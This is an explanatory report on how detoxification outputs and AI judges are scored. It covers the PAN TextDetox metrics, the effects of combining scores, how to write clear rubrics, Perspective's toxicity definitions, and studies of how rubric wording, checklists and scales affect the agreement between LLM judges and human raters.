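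PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) is the task page for a detoxification competition. In one example, a rude order to delete a page and keep quiet becomes "delete the page". The competition covers only explicit toxicity, meaning rude words in a message that also has neutral content. It leaves out sarcasm and hatred of a group, so the results don't cover the polite racism that Perspective often missed.

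Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared scorers on human labels from the 2024 competition. Twenty systems rewrote 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The dataset has 16,600 rewrites instead of the full 18,000, presumably because some systems skipped some languages. Native speakers answered three questions about each rewrite:

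- **Fluency.** Is it grammatical and readable (yes, partially or no)?
- **Content.** Does it keep the meaning of the original (yes or no)?
- **Toxicity.** Which is more toxic, the original, the rewrite or neither? The order of the two texts was random.

For each language and criterion, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the scorer's scores and the labels. They tested the AI judges on the outputs of six systems and used the outputs of the other 14 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B as a specialised judge. The other judges, which they prompted without fine-tuning, included GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 3.3 70B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

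### Comparing the input, the output and the reference

Each rewrite comes with the toxic input and a reference that a person wrote. None of the 2024 competition's scorers used both. The toxicity classifier scored the rewrite alone, the similarity score compared it with the input, and the fluency score, ChrF, counted the character sequences it shared with the reference.

Protasov and colleagues built scores that use all three texts. For content, they took embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and combined two cosines. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $r$ for the reference, the score is

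$$\text{similarity} = 0.4\,\cos(x, y) + 0.6\,\cos(y, r)$$

The comparison with the input penalises an output that loses part of the message. The comparison with the reference raises the score of an output that had to change many words, as the human rewrite also did. Such an output scores 0.78 if its cosine is 0.60 with the input and 0.90 with the reference.

For toxicity, they used the probability $P$ that a classifier gives to a text being non-toxic, and two rules:

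$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(y) < P(x) \\ 1 & \text{if } P(y) \ge P(r) \end{cases}$$

An output that seems more toxic than the input scores 0, and one that seems at least as clean as the reference scores 1. The paper gives no formula for outputs in between. The reference matters because a classifier can give harmless text a low score because of its subject. If a polite human rewrite gets only 0.70, an equally polite output would score about 0.70 on the old measure and 1 on the new one. The input matters because the aim is to improve on it, and because the annotators also compared the output with the input.

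Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues adopted both ideas for a competition in 15 languages, described in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (2025), and their results show two side effects. Human references score exactly 1 for toxicity in every language because each one is compared with itself, which partly explains why no team beat them on the automatic score. More seriously, the first rule doesn't apply to an unchanged toxic sentence, because it is never more toxic than itself. A baseline that copied every input scored 0.53 for toxicity in English and 0.73 in Amharic.

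One way to correct this would be to measure how far the output has moved from the input towards the reference:

$$\frac{P(y) - P(x)}{P(r) - P(x)}$$

The score could be the output's gain in classifier probability over the input, divided by the reference's gain over the input. With probabilities of 0.05 for the input, 0.60 for the output and 0.90 for the reference, the output scores 0.65. A copy of the input scores 0. This method would need a separate rule for cases where the classifier rates the reference no better than the input.

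### Results by criterion

No kind of scorer was best on all three criteria.

| Criterion | Scorer compared with the prompted judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Combined embedding similarity | Better than the judges in six of nine languages |
| Fluency | XCOMET-lite, a compressed metric of the COMET family | Usually worse than the best judge |
| Toxicity | Classifier with the relative score | Better than the judges only in Chinese |

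On content, the judges won in English, Russian and Spanish. The similarity score's lead elsewhere is more impressive than it looks, because a graded score can't reach a correlation of 1 with yes-or-no labels. It ranks texts that people left tied. If a share $p$ of the labels are "yes", even a score that puts every "yes" above every "no" reaches only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.69 when 80% of the labels are "yes". The judges answered yes or no, so a perfect judge could have reached 1.

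On fluency, ChrF's correlation was near zero in five languages, including English. It penalises any rewrite that uses different words from the reference, however natural it sounds. XCOMET-lite did better than the AI judges in Amharic, Chinese and English, but a judge did better in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian.

Even the best fluency scorer agreed only weakly with people. In the tests by Dementieva and colleagues, every prompted judge had a correlation below 0.35 with human fluency labels, and the organisers decided that none was good enough to score fluency in the competition. This may be partly because people and judges assessed different things. People labelled whether a rewrite was less fluent than its original, while the judges were asked only whether the rewrite was natural. People could therefore pass a rewrite that was as badly spelt as the original comment, while the judge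 failed it.

The fluency labels were also mostly positive (11,295 of 12,279 training examples), and models fine-tuned on them learned to label everything fluent. With labels this skewed, a graded score such as XCOMET-lite's can reach a correlation of at most about 0.47. A low correlation on fluency is therefore weaker evidence of a poor scorer than the same correlation on content would be.

On toxicity, GPT-4.1-mini was consistently strong, and the DeepSeek model was the best prompted judge in Russian. The fine-tuned Llama model led in five languages, including Chinese, the only language in which the classifier beat the prompted judges. The judges had an advantage because their prompt asked which of two texts was more toxic, the same question the annotators had answered.

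The fine-tuned model would probably do less well on new comments than its lead suggests. Protasov and colleagues divided the data by system, not by sentence, so the model had trained on other labelled rewrites of the same 100 sentences. Some test rewrites may have been identical to training examples, since several systems could have made the same obvious edit of deleting the rude word.

The toxicity result for Russian did not hold on a second dataset, which contains 15 systems' rewrites of 875 Russian sentences. On the Russian part of the main dataset, nearly all the judges had beaten the classifier with the relative score, but on the second dataset the classifier beat both judges tested. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that the relative score depends on the references, which may have been better in the second dataset. Each of them had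 passed checks with at least 90% agreement.

### Is content preservation a matching problem?

Protasov and colleagues explain the success of embeddings on content by calling it a matching problem. The task is to check whether two texts have the same content, and embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together. This is plausible, but toxicity was also scored by comparing two texts, and the AI judges did better on it. The difference is probably that cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can indicate whether two texts match but not which of them is ruder.

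The explanation also depends on which mistakes detoxification systems make. Cosine similarity barely changes when a rewrite drops a "not" or changes a number, so a system that rewrote "Don't delete the damn page" as "Delete the page" would still get a high score. The scorer can do well in this test if such errors are rare and most bad rewrites drop or garble part of the message.

Some of the judges' errors on content may also come from the competition's prompt rather than from a general weakness at matching. The judge has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and the prompt includes one example of each answer. Turning a rude question about someone's behaviour into "Why do you act so bad?" counts as keeping the meaning. Turning "a gang of idiots", said of a political party, into "They just dont know their stuff" counts as a significant difference. Both rewrites soften an insult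 and keep a complaint, so a judge could reasonably be unsure how much change is allowed.

Similarity to the toxic input often agreed with human judgments better than similarity to the reference did, yet the combined score gives the reference the larger weight. The researchers had added the reference because they expected a comparison with the input alone to work badly when a rewrite changes many words.

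This could happen because the annotators compared the rewrite with the original, and the reference is only one of many acceptable rewrites. In PAN's example, the reference drops the order to keep quiet. An output such as "Please delete the page and stop talking" keeps more of the original but is less like the reference. Combining the scores for similarity to the original and to the reference can still help if their errors differ.

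This finding helps developers, because a live system has no reference. It also weakens the objection that the similarity score had an unfair advantage over the judges. The score used a human answer that was missing from the judges' prompt, which contained only two texts, but that answer was apparently not the main reason the score performed well.

The judges are a bigger limitation. They date from 2025 or earlier, several were small or cheap models even then, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. The toxicity result would probably hold, since 2026 judges rated toxicity more accurately than Detoxify or Perspective on English sentences. The content result is the most likely to change, because GPT-4.1-mini had already outperformed the embeddings in three languages and a current model might do so in more.

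### Multiplying the scores into one

Competitions need a single ranking, so the organisers multiply the three scores for each rewrite and average the products over all $n$ rewrites:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{toxicity}_k \times \text{similarity}_k \times \text{fluency}_k$$

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a toxicity score of 1 means a clean text. Suppose the input is "Delete the damn page and shut up", and three outputs get these invented scores:

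| Output | Toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please have a look at the page. | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Delete the damn page. | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The input, unchanged | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The last row shows why to multiply the three scores. A plain average gives two thirds of the marks to a system that changes nothing, while the product gives it zero. Multiplying each rewrite's scores before averaging also means that a system earns little by being polite on some sentences and faithful on others, because each rewrite has to do well on all three criteria.

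Multiplying the scores gives 0.45 for both outputs in the first two rows, although they have different problems. One is polite but has lost the instruction, so a help desk would reject it. The other has kept the instruction but also a rude word, so a children's site would reject it. Anyone who sees only 0.45 can't tell which problem to fix.

Multiplying the scores also gives the criteria hidden weights, which depend on how widely each scorer's scores vary. Suppose output A scores 0.9 for non-toxicity and output B scores 0.6, but B keeps the content better. If one embedding model gives them similarities of 0.40 and 0.80, B wins by 0.48 to 0.36 (leaving fluency aside). If another model scores nearly everything high and gives them 0.90 and 0.95, A wins by 0.81 to 0.57. B has the higher similarity under both models, so the winner changes only because the second model's scores are closer together.

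The 2025 results include a near-perfect tie of this kind. In Hindi, two teams had almost the same joint score with different strengths:

| Hindi system | Toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score | Joint score with the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Pratham | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.849 | 0.631 | 0.758 |
| Jiaozipi | 0.908 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.701 |

For the last column, the organisers replaced the toxicity and similarity scores with verdicts from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and kept XCOMET-lite for fluency. This column covers 100 sentences per language instead of 600, so some of the differences between the two rankings may be due to chance.

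A joint score also inherits errors from its component scores. In Amharic, copying the toxic input unchanged had a joint score of 0.461, higher than the 0.412 for GPT-4's rewrites. The copy did better than GPT-4 on all three component scores, including toxicity (0.730 to 0.699), so multiplying them did not cause this ranking. The fine-tuned judge gave the copy 0.5 for toxicity, meaning "equally toxic", and GPT-4 then had the higher joint score, 0.482 to the copy's 0.380.

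Changing the scorers moved OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the organisers' baselines, from 12th to joint first among the 20 automatic systems in English. Its similarity score rose from 0.768 with embeddings to 0.995 with the AI judge, which suggests that it reworded freely but kept the meaning. The judge's score is probably more accurate here, because English is one of the languages where AI judges' scores matched human ratings better than embedding scores did.

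The overall winner changed as well. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the system that came first on the automatic score and third with the judge, or second if the human references are excluded. Its lead on the automatic score was only 0.0002 in the nine languages with training data.

Researchers still sometimes rank models by the product of the three scores, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *CausalDetox* (2026) instead reports fluency separately from toxicity, which it measures as the average drop in Detoxify score from input to output.

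Another option is to set a minimum for each criterion. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way. A classifier must place the output in the non-toxic class, and content and fluency must each reach a threshold that suits the application. A developer can then report the share of outputs that pass each test and the share that pass all three. If 90% pass on toxicity, 70% on content and 95% on fluency, content needs the most work. The developer has to set the thresholds using human labels for the particular scorer and language, since a cosine of 0.8 indicates a different degree of similarity in each embedding model.

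## What a clear rubric is and where each scorer keeps it

The organisers of the detoxification competition had to define "keeps the meaning" twice. For the AI judge, they wrote a question with one example of each answer. For the similarity score, their choices of references, embedding model and two weights took the place of a written definition, because they determined which rewrites scored well.

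*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria in ordinary language. Each criterion should be independent of the others, and different people who check it should get the same result. A similarity score has no rubric by this definition, but something in every scorer determines which texts score high, and that serves as its rubric even if nobody wrote it down.

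### Where each scorer's criterion is defined

| Scorer | What defines the criterion | How to change it | What a user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The annotators' instructions and labels | Label the texts again and retrain | The instructions, if the developer published them |
| Similarity score | The reference, the embedding model and the threshold | Replace any of the three | The reference and threshold, but no rule about which differences matter |
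| AI judge | The prompt and the model's training | Edit the prompt or change the model | The prompt and any written reasons |
| Decision model | The prompt and the model's training | Edit the prompt or change the model | The prompt and the probabilities |

A classifier's rubric is fixed once training ends. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 makes a toxicity classifier flag fewer texts, but it can't add a rule that reclaimed slurs are acceptable. To change the definition of toxicity, the developer has to pay people to label the training comments again.

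Some classifiers have no labelling instructions of their own. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes a second group of Perspective models, which Jigsaw trained on comments from the *New York Times*. The labels were tags that the newspaper's moderators had used in their daily work. A former community editor said the moderators had rejected most comments under the single tag "inflammatory" and would have used finer tags if they had known the tags would be used for training. One of the resulting scores estimates how likely a moderator is to reject a comment. Other news sites used it to promote good discussions, so they were applying the newspaper's standards without a written version to consult.

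An AI judge or a decision model gets its rubric from the prompt, so a user can read it, edit it and rescore old texts. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators. If $J$ is the judge, $p$ the user's request, $x$ the response and $r$ the rubric, the score is

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge and the same rubric. A decision model is harder to inspect than an AI judge that writes out its reasons, because the user can read the rubric but can't see how the model interpreted it.

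The model also applies an idea of toxicity that it learned during training, so the prompt is only part of the rubric. Yue (2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question that human raters had answered for 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the human labels.

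Yue then told Haiku in the prompt that addressing someone is not toxic in itself. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, this widened the gap between Haiku's trend and the human trend from 1.24 to about 1.50 percentage points per level of reply. A prompt is easy to edit, but the edit may not change the criterion as intended.

#### Is a reference a rubric?

A reference is arguably only an example of a good answer. A rubric explains which differences matter, but the reference "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol" doesn't show whether taking the tablet with food is as important as avoiding alcohol.

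Law exams provide some evidence for this objection. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a German study in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 exam scripts. All had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. German law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong, even if it departs from the model solution. Nagl concludes that similarity to a reference fails six of eight requirements for grading such answers, including fair treatment of alternative solutions. The two exceptions are reliability and cost.

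A reference answer alone is not a rubric, but it acts as one when combined with an embedding model and a threshold, because the three together determine whether any output passes or fails. This kind of rubric is hard to correct. When it scores an output wrongly, the developer can add another reference or move the threshold, but neither change can express a rule such as "a missing alcohol warning is worse than a missing greeting".

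### Perspective's two definitions of toxicity

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Rieder and Skop quote different wording from the instructions for the people who labelled Perspective's training comments, which defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that either condition was enough under the second wording.

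Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 60 are likely to drive people away and 40 are both. Under the public definition, which requires both, 40 comments are toxic. Under the labelling instructions, which require only one or the other, 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 are toxic. The extra 80 would include friendly banter such as "Wrong again, you muppet", and perhaps a calm but graphic description of a road accident, which could put readers off without being rude.

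The instructions were also unclear. "Or otherwise" can introduce a separate reason for the label, or it can suggest that rude comments are one kind of comment that drives people away. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) quotes the same phrase from the definition behind Perspective's "severe toxicity" score. Annotators also saw eight examples and took a test on comments with known answers, so part of the rubric was in those examples and answers.

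The mismatch's effect on Perspective's scores is unknown. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues don't estimate how many labels it changed, and annotators may have followed their own sense of rudeness regardless of the instructions. Jigsaw's wording also varied between datasets. The question put to Civil Comments raters, which Yue reused as a prompt, requires both conditions. Two classifiers trained on different Jigsaw data can therefore follow different definitions, even though both output a score named "toxicity".

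If an AI judge's prompt contained the same mistake, a developer could replace "or otherwise" with "and" and rescore the texts the same day. Users of Perspective could not change its labels or retrain it, and they had no reason to suspect a mismatch unless they looked up the labelling instructions.

### Five properties of a clear rubric

Roy and colleagues test whether each rubric item measures one behaviour, has consistent scoring conditions, can be judged from the available material, describes high and low scores concretely and has clear limits. The table uses a similar list, but separates boundary cases from the choice between the source and general knowledge.

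| Property | Failing item | Problem | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per item | "The answer gives the dose and warns about alcohol." | An answer may do only one of these. | Two items, one for the dose and one for alcohol |
| Observable evidence | "The patient will follow the advice." | The judge can't observe the patient. | "The answer states how often to take the tablets." |
| Stated boundary cases | "Texts with slurs are toxic." | The item ignores quoted slurs. | "A slur is not toxic if the writer quotes it to object to it." |
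| Described score levels | "Rate the tone from 1 to 3." | Judges may differ on what earns a 2. | "1: insults the reader. 2: curt, but no insult. 3: polite." |
| Stated scope | "Every statement is correct." | Judges may use the leaflet or their own medical knowledge. | "The leaflet supports every statement." |

Perspective's labelling instructions lack at least two of these properties. They combine rudeness and the effect on readers in one label, and an annotator has to predict that effect because the comment alone doesn't show it.

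*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests looking for the word "and" in rubric items, because it usually joins two items that should be separate. It also advises writing the required fact into the item. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada" because the judge doesn't have to supply the answer. A good model already knows that Ottawa is the capital, but it can't know the correct dose on an unfamiliar leaflet.

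Items that are clear individually can still overlap, and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) warns that overlapping items penalise the same mistake twice. If one item requires the alcohol warning and another requires every warning in the leaflet, a response that omits the alcohol warning loses two marks.

Automatically written rubrics often have such faults. Roy and colleagues had three language models check rubrics from five earlier methods against five tests. The average rubric item passed between 2.1 and 4.4 of the tests, depending on the method.

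### Rewriting "Is the answer accurate?"

A judge with a vague rubric can miss a serious mistake. Roy and colleagues give the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics for 30 days. A judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises 60 days, because the rubric doesn't include checking the shop's policy.

"Is the answer accurate?" has the same weakness. An answer about the leaflet could count as accurate because it is true, because it matches the leaflet or because it leaves out nothing important. A clearer rubric has two items.

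**Item 1. Does the leaflet support every factual statement in the answer?**

- Use only the leaflet, even if you know from elsewhere that a statement is true or false.
- Accept a statement that follows from the leaflet by rewording or simple arithmetic.
- Treat a weaker version of an instruction as a contradiction.
- Ignore anything that the answer leaves out.
- Give 2 if the leaflet supports every statement. Give 1 if at least one statement lacks support but none contradicts the leaflet. Give 0 if any statement contradicts it.

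**Item 2. Does the answer tell the patient not to drink any alcohol?** Answer yes or no.

The table compares the verdicts that a careful reader could defend under each rubric.

| Answer | "Is the answer accurate?" | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tablet twice a day with food. Alcohol is fine. | no | 0 | no |
| One tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol, which can damage the liver. | yes (it is true) or no (the leaflet doesn't mention the liver) | 1 | yes |
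| One tablet twice a day with food. | yes (it is true) or no (the warning is missing) | 2 | no |
| Two tablets a day with food. Do not drink alcohol. | yes (the total is right) or no (the leaflet gives no total) | 2 | yes |
| One tablet twice a day with food. Avoid heavy drinking. | yes (it is sound advice) or no (the leaflet bans all alcohol) | 0 | no |

A judge that takes "accurate" to mean "true" would pass the last four answers. Under the new rubric, only "Two tablets a day" gets full marks on both items. The rule about weaker instructions matters for the last answer. A strict entailment test would accept that answer, because anyone who must not drink at all must also avoid heavy drinking.

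The new rubric still has a gap. A patient told to take "two tablets a day" might swallow both at breakfast, and neither item covers this, so the author would have to add a third about spacing the doses. A clear rubric covers only the errors its author thought of, so it is worth testing on real outputs before anyone relies on it.

A developer can also have the judge quote the leaflet sentence behind each verdict, which makes wrong verdicts easier to find. But as Nagl cautions, a quotation doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion. Only experiments can show whether judges follow the clearer wording.

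### Vague wording and disagreement about values

Two people who disagree about the liver statement are probably answering different questions, one checking whether it is true and the other whether it is in the leaflet. Once the rubric names the leaflet as the standard, both will check the statement against it and should agree.

People often disagree about toxicity for reasons other than unclear instructions. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Better-worded instructions might have narrowed some of these differences, but they probably wouldn't have removed the effect of having been harassed.

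One way to separate the two is to ask people whether they accept the clarified rule, as well as whether they can apply it. Take the rule "Every slur is toxic, whoever writes it". Two raters could apply it to a thousand comments and agree on nearly every one, even if one of them thinks it is unfair to people who have reclaimed a slur. Their high κ would show that the rule is easy to follow, but not that they agree about toxicity.

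A developer who finds this kind of disagreement has to choose one view or report both. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to produce a score that reflects how much people agree, and to document systematic differences between groups instead of averaging them away.

### Does a precise rubric hide the choice?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that AI judges settle the meaning of contested terms without anyone noticing. A word such as "harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even a reader who has settled on emotional harm must decide how much of it counts as harmful. A judge that has to return one label must choose both a meaning and a boundary. The verdict then looks like a neutral application of the rubric, although it depends on a value judgment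 the user might have made differently.

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to look for library books that a state law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". The Bible has passages that could count. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the Bible is a borderline case, and nobody has to explain the answer.

People also settle unclear terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A single model can apply its reading to a huge number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no named decision-maker or appeal. The researchers accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful.

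Gur-Arieh and colleagues also reject the usual remedy of tightening a rule until all judges agree. In a study they cite, a panel of models applied principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its models, and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. This suggests to Gur-Arieh and colleagues that several readings are reasonable. They would worry more if the models were unanimous, because one reading would then look like the only correct one. They add that definitions can remove ambiguity, but some vagueness will remain however detailed the rubric is.

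The best reply is that a judge given a vague rubric still settles the question, because it returns a verdict using whichever meaning its training determines. A precise rubric at least puts that choice in writing, so people can see who made it and object. Nagl makes a similar case for exams, where a written standard lets a student challenge how the examiner applied each criterion. The standard doesn't have to bind the examiner completely, since German law treats a point scheme as an aid from which examiners may depart.

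A precise rubric can also leave room for doubt by including a "borderline" verdict for texts that a person should review. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves describe a moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can then revise the wording. Such a system still needs a written policy, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

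The criticism is still partly right. The author of a rubric may have no authority over the people it affects, and a precise rule can discourage others from reopening the question. How much this matters depends on the criterion. There is little to deliberate about when checking whether "two tablets a day" follows from a leaflet, so a precise rule does almost no harm there. A precise rule about reclaimed slurs can silence the people it was meant to protect, and they should have a say in it before an AI judge applies it to millions of comments.

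## Whether a clearer rubric makes an AI judge more reliable

Two AI judges may interpret a vague rubric differently, so clearer wording should make their verdicts more reliable. Reliability could mean that a judge repeats its own verdicts, that different judges agree, or that judges agree with people. In experiments that vary the rubric, clearer wording often increases judges' agreement with people. Sometimes it only increases their agreement with each other, and some small or old judges barely respond to the wording.

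### Adding criteria, steps and examples

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general language models with five judge prompts. Their 534 items covered eight yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting harmful advice or deciding whether two short statements mean the same. The prompts included a basic instruction, detailed criteria and a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which guides the model through its reasoning. After two rounds of screening, 12 models and three prompts remained.

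GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt did best, with an F1 of 0.96. Larger models generally did better with more guidance, while most smaller ones did better with a simpler prompt. Biskupski and Kleber put the dividing line at 14 billion parameters in their conclusion but at 32 billion in their discussion, with Qwen2.5 14B as an exception. The difference affects only one finalist, Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Size doesn't explain every result, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of its time, also did better with simpler prompts.

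More detail made almost no difference to repeatability. When the researchers ran each remaining judge five times with randomness set to its minimum, agreement between runs was never below 95.5%, and it differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between prompts. On the similarity task, the longer prompts sometimes led several models to answer "somewhat similar", although the prompt allowed only two verdicts. One person labelled all 534 items, so the 0.96 figure measures agreement with that person's labels alone.

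Those prompts changed several things at once. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested some edits separately, on school essays and on responses to instructions. The table gives Kendall's τ between each judge's scores and human ratings.

| Change | Task | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per item instead of one for all | Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 |
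| One call per item instead of one for all | Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 |
| Context and three examples added | Word choice in essays | GPT-4o | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Context and three examples added | Word choice in essays | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.547 | 0.507 |

Asking about each item in a separate call made the biggest difference. When the judges answered all the items about a response in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Context and examples helped GPT-4o with word choice but made Llama slightly worse, so an edit that helps one judge can hurt another. On the instruction task, where the examples came from different instructions, adding examples to separate calls gave no clear gain.

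Splitting one overall rating into smaller items did not consistently help. For following instructions, GPT-4o reached a τ of 0.536 with an overall rating and 0.464 with separate yes-or-no items. That comparison is probably biased against the items, because a graded score can reach a τ of at most about 0.71 against yes-or-no labels. The human raters used the original rubrics throughout and only the judges received the edited ones, so a successful edit brought the judge closer to how those raters had understood the task.

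Rewriting the items themselves helped in a study by van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. The study compared experts' answers with those of five language models on a 21-item checklist, applied to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder. The checklist is designed for research that sorts people into groups by how they change over time. On one item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so the models had probably interpreted that item in a consistently different way from the experts.

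Van der Kuil and colleagues then replaced vague terms with observable ones and split double questions such as "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" They also removed if–then follow-ups and asked only about information that a paper would normally state. The revised checklist raised both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Some of the gain may come from easier questions, since dropping an if–then follow-up removes a step of reasoning as well as an ambiguity. Disagreements on those 38 papers had also guided the revision, although the researchers later used the revised checklist on papers about two other subjects.

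A more detailed rubric helps on some criteria but not others. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, it helped on toxicity but not on sentiment, and it made answer graders stricter but no more accurate.

### Checklists, scales and the number of levels

A checklist replaces a rating such as 4 out of 5 with yes-or-no questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites CheckEval, an earlier method whose checklists raised agreement.

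*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares yes-or-no grading of research reports with grading that also allows partial credit. Measured against human labels, three AI judges had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) of 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grading, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed.

Part of that 20-point gap arises because a random guess is less likely to be right with three verdicts than with two. If the labels were evenly split, guessing would score about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. On that assumption, the judges covered a little under half of the distance from guessing to a perfect score with two verdicts, and about a third with three. Partial credit still did worse, but the raw gap exaggerates the difference.

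A third verdict does little harm if its boundary is clear. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, has nine AI judgments for each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. Dividing the verdict "not satisfied" into "contradicted" and "unsatisfied" lowered agreement among the judgments only from a κ of 0.836 to 0.819. It is easier to decide whether a text contradicts a requirement than whether it "partly" meets one. The κ values measure how well AI judges agree with each other, not with people, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores.

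Yes-or-no items still leave the judge to decide how much is enough for a yes. Suppose an item asks whether an answer warns about alcohol, and the answer says, "Go easy on the wine." Some readers might count this as a warning and others might not. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts had failed, but less often on the items the experts had passed. The researchers suspect that the judges were stricter than the experts about partial fulfilment. A sentence in the rubric about how to score partial answers would address this more directly than another level on the scale.

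For graded scores, the range of the scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. All three scales allowed fractions, so they differed only in range. The table shows the *intraclass correlation* between the average human score and the average judge score. It is 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike a rank correlation, it falls if either the humans or the AI judges always score higher.

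| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS Benchmark) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All six sets | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but their evidence is thin, because each set contained only 25 items and the best scale differed between similarity and chatbot answers. The 0–10 scale also did worse than both a shorter and a longer scale, which is odd. Human raters agreed least with each other on that scale too, so inconsistent human ratings may explain some of the dip.

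The differences between criteria were much larger. On every scale, agreement was above 0.83 for toxicity and below 0.6 for summary quality. Each judge's scores also changed more from scale to scale for summaries and chatbot answers than for similarity and toxicity, so the choice of scale matters more when the criterion is loosely defined.

An AI judge may not distinguish between all the levels on its scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its scores fell into only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A 7 and a 9 from that judge therefore meant much the same. GPT-4 is old, and current judges may distinguish more levels, but a developer can easily check this on a small labelled sample before relying on a long scale.

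### When a judge ignores the criterion

Better wording in a rubric can help only if it affects the judge's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge responses from four other models, then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, and some of its scores were above 0.8.

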